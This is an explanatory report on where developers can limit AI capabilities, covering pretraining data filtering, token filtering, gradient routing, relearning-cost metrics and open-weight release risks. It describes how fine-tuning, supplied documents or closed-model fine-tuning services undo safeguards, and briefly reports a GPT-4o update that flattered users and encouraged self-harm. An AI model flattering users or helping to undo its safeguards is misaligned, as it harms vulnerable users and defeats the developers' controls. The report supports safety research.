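# Where AI capabilities can be limited, from pretraining to routing

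## What it means to limit a model's capabilities

Limiting an AI model's capabilities means keeping its ability in some field below a chosen level, for everyone or for some users. The models behind systems such as ChatGPT write software and answer graduate-level science questions, and developers may want to limit them because the same abilities would help someone trying to break into a network or grow a pathogen. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

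A developer can limit a model's capabilities during initial training (pretraining), in later rounds of training, or after training, in the software around the model. Each of these stages is an intervention point. The target domain is the subject that a limit is meant to remove, and the retained capabilities are everything the limit should leave intact, including capabilities in neighbouring subjects.

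### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers called weights. Software cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses its weights to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An engineer therefore can't remove a model's knowledge of virology by deleting a line of code, and every limit has to work indirectly.

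Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process trillions of tokens of text for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and continues any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This changes the network's weights somewhat, so that it behaves like an assistant or a specialist. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse certain requests.

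In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an attempt scores well. The score may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A practice task with an automatic score is called a reinforcement learning environment. Training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned rewards. In mathematics and programming, this has produced models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

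Once the weights are finished, engineers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and set permissions for which tools it may use. Around the model they build scaffolding, also called a harness, which is software that plans, stores notes, calls the tools and tries again after a failure. The result is an agent that can work through a long task with little supervision. Its performance depends partly on its run-time budget, which is how much computation it may use on a single request.

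Routing is the last stage at which capabilities can be limited. A router selects which model will answer a request, based on the request itself and whatever the developer knows about the sender. ChatGPT already combines several models of different sizes. A router can send a request that looks risky to a less capable fallback, or reserve the strongest model for an access tier of vetted users.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, in practice, these steps overlap and repeat, and that different companies sometimes carry out different steps.

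### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when someone competent tries to get the best out of it, while a disposition is what it tends to do by default. A model that declines to explain a chemical synthesis shows a disposition to refuse, but it may still be able to explain the synthesis.

The two also behave differently when researchers try to measure them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who say "propensity" for disposition, start from a standard formula in psychological testing:

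P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. The formula for dispositions multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only within a middle range. The paper's example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays best on average, and a system can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious.

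A limit on capability only needs to bring θ well below the difficulty of the dangerous tasks and keep it there, whereas a disposition needs tuning because a model can also refuse too much. European regulators also distinguish between the two. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for large AI models lists propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what a model's surroundings allow it to do), as well as capabilities, as things providers should look at.

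A model's capabilities include factual knowledge, such as which organism causes a disease, and practised skills, such as finding the fault in a program by running it, reading the error and revising the guess. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. They get systematic practice during reinforcement learning.

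The two are hard to separate, which complicates filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026) concede in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that their filter removes text *about* a subject, while an ideal filter would remove whatever text makes a model better *at* it. For example, a passage with no medical facts may still teach a way of reasoning that helps with diagnosis.

### Not learned, suppressed, withheld

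When a limited model fails at something, it may be in any of three states, and a single failed test can't tell them apart.

The capability may be **not learned**, meaning the weights never acquired it. This happens in pretraining when developers leave out the relevant text, and in reinforcement learning when they never let the model practise the skill.

A capability may be **suppressed**, meaning that the weights still hold it but later training hides it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning suppress a capability whenever they teach a model to refuse. Many attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject also seem to suppress the capability rather than remove it.

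A capability may also be **withheld**, meaning the system has it but some users cannot use it. Tool permissions, run-time budgets and routing work this way.

Suppression relies on an old distinction, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also draws, between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a small demonstration. It collected 300 ordinary responses from three models and found no instance of a certain kind of unrealistic solution, although the models could reconstruct such content when prompts asked for it directly. The difference between the two conditions is clear, though with 300 samples the true rate in ordinary responses could still be as high as 1.2%.

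*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a borderline case. Its method steers what a model learns about the target domain into a small reserved part of the weights, then sets that part to zero. A single training run then produces a copy with the knowledge and a copy largely without it, and a developer could publish the stripped copy while withholding the full one. The three states therefore describe a particular copy of a model as particular people can use it, not a training run.

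### Which resource undoes the limit, and who holds it

Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If that is right, one has to ask which of seven resources would undo a limit, how much of that resource it would take, and who has it, rather than whether the limit holds.

| Resource | What it can bring back | Who tends to hold it |
|---|---|---|
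| Target-domain data | Knowledge that the weights lack | Specialists, or anyone where the material is public |
| Fine-tuning compute | Suppressed abilities cheaply; unlearned ones at greater cost | Anyone who can rent chips |
| The weights | The freedom to retrain the model and run it without outside filters | Everyone after an open release; otherwise the developer |
| Tools | Facts and actions beyond the model's own reach | The developer, and customers who connect their own |
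| Better scaffolding | Success on long tasks that the bare model abandons | Any competent programmer with access to the model |
| Another model | Answers, or training examples to learn from | Users of rival or openly released models |
| Vetted access | The withheld version itself | People the developer approves |

A model's weights are little help with a capability the model never learned unless their new owner also has data to teach it. Data can help even without the weights. Shilov and colleagues, for example, expect their method to fail when someone supplies the missing information at run time. Another model can provide much of what else is needed. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

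How a developer can limit a model depends most on who holds its weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor usage, cap the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut a user off or retire the model. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can't do any of these things to that copy.

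Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than 3 million times a month.

Withholding therefore stops working once a model is openly released. Filters, routers and access tiers are separate software, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Suppression lasts only until someone fine-tunes it away. After release, the property that matters is tamper resistance, meaning how well a limit survives changes to the weights.

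Some releases fall between fully open and fully closed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes gated releases, researcher-only releases, and staged releases that gradually widen access. Hosting a model doesn't fully protect it, either. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through their servers, and Casper and colleagues point to several papers in which researchers used that service to undo safeguards. Open weights also have benefits, including private use, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies, so keeping every model closed isn't a complete answer.

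### Measuring a limit

Most of the measurements use *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Suppose the next word in a medical article is "femur". A model that gave "femur" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.0. A good limit raises the loss on target-domain text without changing it on other text.

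Loss takes little compute to measure and works even on tiny models, but it is only a proxy for capability. Average loss can rise because the model predicts a few tokens very badly while still predicting the rest well. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and ruled it out in their own results. A high loss also doesn't prove that a model would fail at a practical task.

**Relearning cost** is the fine-tuning needed to bring a limited model back to the level of an unlimited one:

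relearning cost = the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens after which the limited model's target-domain loss ≤ the unlimited model's loss

Researchers sometimes count training steps or compute instead of tokens. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an unlimited model has a loss of 2.5 on medical text. Limited model A starts at 3.4 and needs 40 million tokens of medical text to reach 2.5. Limited model B starts at 4.0 and needs 5 million. Before fine-tuning, B seems more thoroughly limited than A, but undoing its limit takes one eighth as many tokens. Rathi and Radford saw this pattern in real models when they compared filtered models with an "unlearned" one.

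Fast recovery is also the best available sign that a capability was suppressed rather than absent. Fine-tuning can bring out an existing ability or teach a new one, and there is no sharp line between the two. The sensible baseline is a model that never saw the target-domain data. If the limited model recovers the capability much faster than the baseline learns it, some of the capability was still in the limited model's weights.

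**Compute slowdown** expresses a limit as wasted training. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that went into training:

compute slowdown = compute spent on the limited model ÷ compute at which an unlimited model reaches the same target-domain loss

In another invented example, a developer trains a filtered model with 100 units of compute, and an unfiltered model would reach the same medical loss with 2 units. The slowdown is 100/2, or 50. Rathi and Radford's formula inverts this ratio, which would give 1/50, but they also report their results as multiples.

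These multiples can get very large, and some algebra shows why. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute, L = kC^(−α), where k is a constant and the exponent α is small. Putting that into the definition gives

compute slowdown = (limited model's loss ÷ loss of an unlimited model trained with equal compute)^(1/α)

If α were 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the exponent 1/α would be 20, and a target-domain loss only 20% higher than normal would become a slowdown of 1.2^20, or about 38. So a slowdown in the thousands, such as Rathi and Radford report for their largest models, does not mean that the model is thousands of times worse at anything. It also does not measure how much training an attacker would need to relearn the capability, because the attacker starts from the finished model and uses concentrated data.

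**The cost to retained capabilities** has a simple version and a more telling one. The simple version subtracts the limited model's score on unrelated tests from the unlimited model's: if the scores are 68% and 70%, the cost is 2 points. The other version converts the damage into compute:

compute penalty = 1 − (compute at which an unlimited model reaches the same retained loss ÷ compute spent on the limited model)

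Suppose a limited model trained with 100 units of compute does as well on general text as an unlimited model trained with 90. The penalty is then 10%. Averages over all subjects understate a limit's side effects, because most subjects are far from the target domain. Tests on closely related subjects, such as biology when the target is medicine, are more informative.

**The elicitation gap** separates capability from disposition. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training:

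elicitation gap = score with full elicitation − score by default

Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 hacking exercises in an ordinary chat, but 55 after a skilled team gives it tools, repeated attempts and some fine-tuning. If a new safeguard lowers the first score to 5 but leaves the second at 55, it has changed the model's default behavior without limiting its capabilities.

The elicited score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better team may later get a higher score. The EU's code of practice tries to address this by requiring companies that sign it to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what potential misusers could manage (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

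### Why some experiments use harmless subjects

Some pretraining experiments target dangerous knowledge directly. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues and, separately, Chen and colleagues filtered training text to suppress capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other experiments use a harmless subject as a stand-in. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Researchers use stand-ins mainly because of money. To compare limits fairly, they must train many models from scratch, and the models they can afford are too weak to show dangerous capabilities even without a limit. Medicine is common enough in ordinary text for a small model to learn some of it, and researchers can test the result with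 published exams. With a harmless subject, they also don't have to assemble a collection of hazardous documents.

It is uncertain how far findings from these stand-ins apply to dangerous subjects. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, which Shilov and colleagues think is probably more than a dangerous subject would occupy in real training data. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial systems, with at most 254 million weights in Shilov and colleagues' work and 1.8 billion in Rathi and Radford's. Filtering worked better as models grew within that range, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very large models learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or from documents that a search tool fetches.

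Skills may be harder to limit than knowledge. Medical examinations mostly test knowledge, but finding weaknesses in software also takes practice, and attackers and defenders need much the same training for it. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering can limit capabilities so closely entangled with useful ones.

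## How much a model is trained and what it reads in pretraining

In pretraining, a developer decides how much computation to use and which text to train on. Using less computation makes the model worse at everything. Leaving out some text can make it worse at one subject, although people disagree about how well the effect can be confined to that subject.

### Caps on training compute

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute in a pretraining run as

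C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Under a cap on C, a developer has to build a smaller model or train it on less text. By the power law L = kC^(−α), a tenfold cut in compute would raise loss by about 12% if α were 0.05, since 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12. The exponent needn't be the same for every subject, so some may suffer more than others, but the developer can't choose which. A cap low enough to keep a model from learning dangerous virology would also keep it from learning a good deal of ordinary medicine and programming.

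Unlike more selective limits, caps don't require anyone to define the dangerous subject or find it in the training text. They also leave no hidden knowledge in the weights that someone could easily bring out. But developers can now also use compute at later stages to make a model more capable.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports reinforcement learning experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) on a model with 8 billion weights that practised mathematics problems. Pretraining a model of that size on 500 billion tokens would take roughly 17,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, assuming 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip. Commercial models are pretrained on far more text, so reinforcement learning would be a smaller share of their total compute. Even so, a cap that counted only pretraining would miss a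 lot of compute. Whoever runs the reinforcement learning also picks the tasks, so a model that a cap has held back in everything can catch up in the one skill that people were worried about.

Run-time compute also weakens a cap on training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) relies on a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that one can substitute for the other, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. Taken literally, this means someone whose model got a tenth of the training compute could make up for it by using ten times as much compute on each request. That would be expensive for a company with millions of users, but not for a person who needs a single answer. The substitution probably has limits. The same paper predicts diminishing returns from run-time compute and acknowledges that the two kinds of compute may not be equivalent.

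### Filtering out documents

Data filtering removes text about the target domain before training starts. A classifier, usually a small model trained to sort text, scores how likely each document is to belong to the target domain, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a threshold. Recall is the share of target-domain text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of deleted text that belongs to the target domain. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. For example, a virology filter with a lower threshold catches more dangerous text but usually also deletes more harmless biology.

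The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers wanted an open-weight model that would still lack knowledge of biological threats after other people fine-tuned it. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights).

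They measured this ignorance indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a public test of four-option questions written by subject experts on topics such as dual-use virology and viral vectors. The answers are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous knowledge.

Their filter first searches each training document for keywords that a large language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to the test. Documents with at least two of these keywords go to a classifier. The rest, about 91.6% of the pretraining set, stay in the training data after this search, which takes little compute. The classifier judges documents by their content, so it can keep a notice about covering your cough and reject a text about creating a pathogen. It learned from about 198,000 labelled documents, and running it used 0.83% as much compute as training the model did.

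O'Brien and colleagues combined these parts into two filters. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in the final phase of training, when developers give a model more high-quality and specialist text. The weak filter treats pretraining documents the same way but lets the classifier decide in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers erred on the side of removing too much, as two keywords were enough for either filter to delete a pretraining document. With the weak filter, they replaced the deleted documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the training text roughly steady.

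They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered runs repeated a little text to reach the same total. They stopped training once models could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so these models are weaker than other open models of their size.

The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they present each answer to the model separately and compare the probabilities it assigns. On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models that had gone through circuit breaking,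 a fine-tuning method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a subject. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no loss in their abilities outside biology.

To test whether the ignorance would last, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, drawn from the same collection that had supplied the keywords. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. The filtered models learned some of the biology but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a customer might do with no harmful intent, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged.

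O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens of fine-tuning a lot in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand for little more. They think the real obstacle is the data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create, and assembling a collection of truly hazardous documents might take scarcer expertise. They also admit that nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection relates to how well a model learns from it. A better attack might recover more capability, so the result is a lower bound on what a fine-tuned model can do. It is weak evidence of what a well-funded group with its own specialists could achieve.

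O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether false beliefs would limit a model more than ignorance does. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors in them and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models gained enough general familiarity with biology from the documents to guess better.

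### When someone supplies the missing text

A filter controls only what gets into the weights. To test what happens when the knowledge is in the prompt instead, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. An expert would know each answer, while a non-expert would struggle without the abstract and find the question trivial with it. The researchers tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as the unfiltered one did, so they could still use facts they had not learned in pretraining.

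When circuit breaking was added to filtering, the models failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But no defence tested in the study, alone or in combination, withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

How much this matters depends on what a model adds for someone who already has the right document. A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggested that it adds little, because a person who can find the text with a search tool can also read it without a model. O'Brien (2026), the paper's first author writing for himself, no longer believes this. He thinks he was generalising from a time when people mostly used models as chatbots. He knows how to code but still gets enormous help from a fleet of AI agents that automate his experiments. An agent that can work through a technical paper would help a novice in the same way. O'Brien also worries that *Deep Ignorance* "painted a too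 rosy picture" and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

### Filtering out single tokens

Rathi and Radford argue that a document is too large a unit for filtering pretraining data. An article about growing vegetables in water may include one sentence about salmonella, and a document filter has to either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. They propose filtering individual tokens instead.

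This requires text with a label on every token, which hardly exists, so the researchers produced it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks up a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and had language models describe the features and pick out the medical ones. About 600 passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated one. The second rule lets the filter catch the whole of "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. Labelling an entire pretraining collection this way would cost too much, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a small classifier with 224 million weights. The classifier reads in both directions because whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term depends on the surrounding words.

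They compared two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens as context but ignores the model's errors on them, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from reading them. Removal prevents this but leaves many gaps in the sentences.

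Token filtering is more precise than document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million weights while filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced ability in medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced ability in biology less.

They also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect changes with size. At the largest size, token removal produced a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free conversation, models trained with token filtering gave correct medical answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect on other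 sciences or the humanities.

Slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 times correspond to losses that are much closer together. With an exponent α of 0.05, again only for illustration, medical loss would be about 56% and 19% above normal. The amounts of training needed to reverse the two methods are also closer. In the 1.8-billion-weight models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing an unlearning method, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Token removal therefore takes about nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering. For an open-weight model, that ratio matters more than the difference in slowdown, which is more than 200-fold.

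Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in randomly flipped labels made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting the threshold very low, which removes nearly all of the medical text and a lot of other text. A large enough model may still learn the retained subjects from what is left, but in Rathi and Radford's experiments, more aggressive filters made the models worse on all subjects.

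### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Filtering pretraining data could make a model harder to control. A model that has never read about a subject might not recognise a dangerous question about it, and might confidently answer with nonsense when it should refuse. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this, since models that had seen fewer examples of toxic language were worse at spotting it.

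Rathi and Radford tested the idea by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. After token removal, the model refused new medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. After loss masking, the model was slightly worse at refusing medical questions than the unfiltered model. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, which would make it useless as an assistant.

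Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This is easier than judging toxicity, because most of the words in a toxic sentence also appear elsewhere in the training data. The explanation also implies that filtered models should struggle to tell one filtered subject from another. A further test supported this, as the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which had been filtered. A developer would therefore have trouble getting a model to discuss one filtered subject and refuse another.

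### What companies have tried and disclosed

In the studies so far, outside researchers or small teams trained fairly small models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one study of its own, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents.

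Chen and colleagues put most of their work into the classifier. They built six kinds, from simple matching of suspicious names to a large Claude model with written instructions on what to flag. On a set of artificial examples, the large model scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94 and was practical to run over the entire pretraining collection. A two-step filter that used both models slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions, when it should have worked better than the small model alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that better classifiers did make better filters, so the problem may be the choice of test examples. Either way, a developer can't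 be sure that a filter works until someone has trained a model on the filtered data.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on weapons-related questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because random guessing gives 25%, and the model's margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, chemistry and biology did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold.

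The effect is real but small, and the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that there wasn't much to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 50% on the biology questions, and filtering brought the score close to chance. The larger drop may be partly because they deleted text much more freely. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge, which they list as future work.

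Other developers disclose less. OpenAI reports in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining, for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues examined several such announcements and found that none said precisely what the company had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether a company made a serious attempt or only used a keyword list.

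### Whether filtering is too blunt for dual-use science

The main objection to filtering is that dangerous and useful biology appear in the same documents. A virologist who studies how a disease spreads between mammals reads much of the same literature as someone who wants to make it spread. Removing only texts about weapons therefore leaves most of the relevant knowledge in place, while removing enough to limit dangerous capabilities also ruins the model for medical research.

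An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has since made this case publicly. He said the company found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects, and that broader filters gave mixed results. Going further, he said, would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen a hosted model's requests and answers. The small drop that Chen and colleagues reported fits the relatively small effects he described. They also found that overly aggressive filters caused damage mainly in chemistry and biology.

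The account includes no figures, though, and it omits details that matter: how careful the filters were, whether harmless science replaced the deleted text, and whether the tests used exam questions or long practical tasks. O'Brien and colleagues did replace deleted documents with harmless science in one version of their filter. They reduced the biology-threat score to chance on the stricter test, with only minor effects on general tests, including high-school and college biology. Rathi and Radford saw only a slight loss in biology when they removed medicine. On this evidence, filters can be much more precise than the objection assumes.

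But these tests measure textbook knowledge. A model could pass college biology and still be of little use to a working virologist, whose questions are much closer to what the filter removed. Neither study measured help with actual research. Both sides may well be right about different users, because a filter can leave a model almost as useful to students but much less useful to specialists.

If so, a company that hosts its own model could train two versions: a filtered one for most people and one also trained on the removed text for vetted scientists. Rathi and Radford suggest this and think it needn't require a second pretraining run. They found that most of the benefits of filtering come early in training, so adding the dual-use text back later should be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still quite expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues mention a cheaper option, which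 is to let trusted users' models look things up in a restricted database, since filtered models can still use information in the text they are given.

The second part of the objection is that as models get better at doing their own research, what they learned in pretraining matters less. A developer could monitor what the model looks up and how it uses the results, but a developer with reliable monitoring hardly needs the filter. This is a strong argument against filtering for hosted models, although no monitoring is perfect and a filter still helps against someone who evades it or steals the weights. The argument fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor downloaded copies. Filtering is most useful for these models, though O'Brien now thinks it isn't enough by itself to protect them.

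A commenter on O'Brien's post worried that a clever enough model could work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows. For example, a model that has never read about explosives but understands chemistry could answer a question about releasing a lot of energy quickly. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the chemistry or the ability to reason, which are what make the model valuable. The experiments can't be used to test this worry, because models with 1.8 or 6.9 billion weights are poor at such reconstruction with or without filtering. They show that filtering removes facts from models that mostly rely on facts. Today's leading models are far more capable, and no public study has tested whether they could infer the missing knowledge.

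### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small part of the training text. They suggest it works less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. They cite two studies in which models trained with toxic and harmful text filtered out were sometimes *easier* to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore seems to suit capabilities better than dispositions, at least when the capability depends mainly on knowledge.

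Hacking is harder to limit by filtering pretraining data, because it takes practised skill as well as specialist facts. Programming textbooks help to teach that skill, and a developer who removed all such text would not have a model it could sell.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot plans to publish the model's weights by 4 November 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the company removed this material from both its mid-training text (mid-training is the specialist late phase of pretraining) and its reinforcement learning environments.

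K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model failed twice as often (19% versus 9.5%), but it still solved about four tasks in five and did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. They also combine the effects of the missing text and the missing practice, so the contribution of each is unknown. Moonshot's announcement, as the two newspapers report it, doesn't include a figure for how much training would restore the lost ability.

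The contrast with biology is still suggestive. O'Brien and colleagues reduced a much weaker model's knowledge of biological threats to the level of guessing, while Moonshot reduced a practised skill in a very strong model by about a tenth. The filters, tests and model sizes all differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and a company could presumably remove more than Moonshot did. In 2025, O'Brien wanted to find out how much offensive hacking knowledge can be filtered out without harming ordinary software engineering. He expected this to be difficult, but noted that he had once thought the same about biology.

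## Confining or suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A filter can only remove text that it recognises. If the classifier misses a passage about virology, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Some researchers therefore change how training updates the weights, either instead of filtering or in addition to it. One approach lets the model learn the target domain but confines the knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete later. Another repeatedly trains the model to get worse at predicting target-domain text.

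### Gradient routing

During training, software works backwards from the prediction error through each layer of the network, calculating how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. This is the weight's gradient. The software then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Normally any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer decide which examples may change which weights.

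They do this with masks, which are multipliers on the signal that travels backwards. For a part v of the network and a training example i, the routed gradient is

G(v) = Σ α(v, u, i) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every part u that receives v's output, and α is the mask for that connection and that example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting one to 0 stops the example from teaching the network anything through that connection. The masks only affect learning, so the model still uses all of its weights to make the prediction.

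To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a model, routed the subject to them during training and deleted them at the end. They then trained the model briefly on other text to repair the damage. They tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on a collection of children's stories. The subject to be removed covered every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which was a fifth of the collection.

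Labelled forest stories can also be left out of the training data, and with perfect labels the filtered model resisted retraining best. But when the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary text, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did.

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. The labelled stories build up features in the spare neurons that are useful for predicting forest stories in general. Those neurons then help to predict the unlabelled stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In another test, they routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal signal. The words most closely aligned with that position came to include Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they hadn't routed those words. An older method with a separate module for each domain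 didn't show this effect, because its forest module took no part in predicting unlabelled stories.

Retained capabilities suffered more as the researchers routed more text. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology documents and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially hurt performance more on the text they wanted to keep. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was 0.18 above normal on biology and 0.03 above normal on web text. The neurons had evidently held something specific to biology, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

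*Memorization Sinks* (2025) suggests one reason for the damage. It used similar masks to keep memorised passages apart from general knowledge. The masked model was worse than a standard one even before any neurons were deleted, and deleting them harmed its general performance more the longer it had trained. The masks controlled which neurons the passages could change, but the rest of the network had apparently come to depend on those neurons. The result may not carry over completely to a subject like virology, because the experiments isolated memorised passages rather than a subject.

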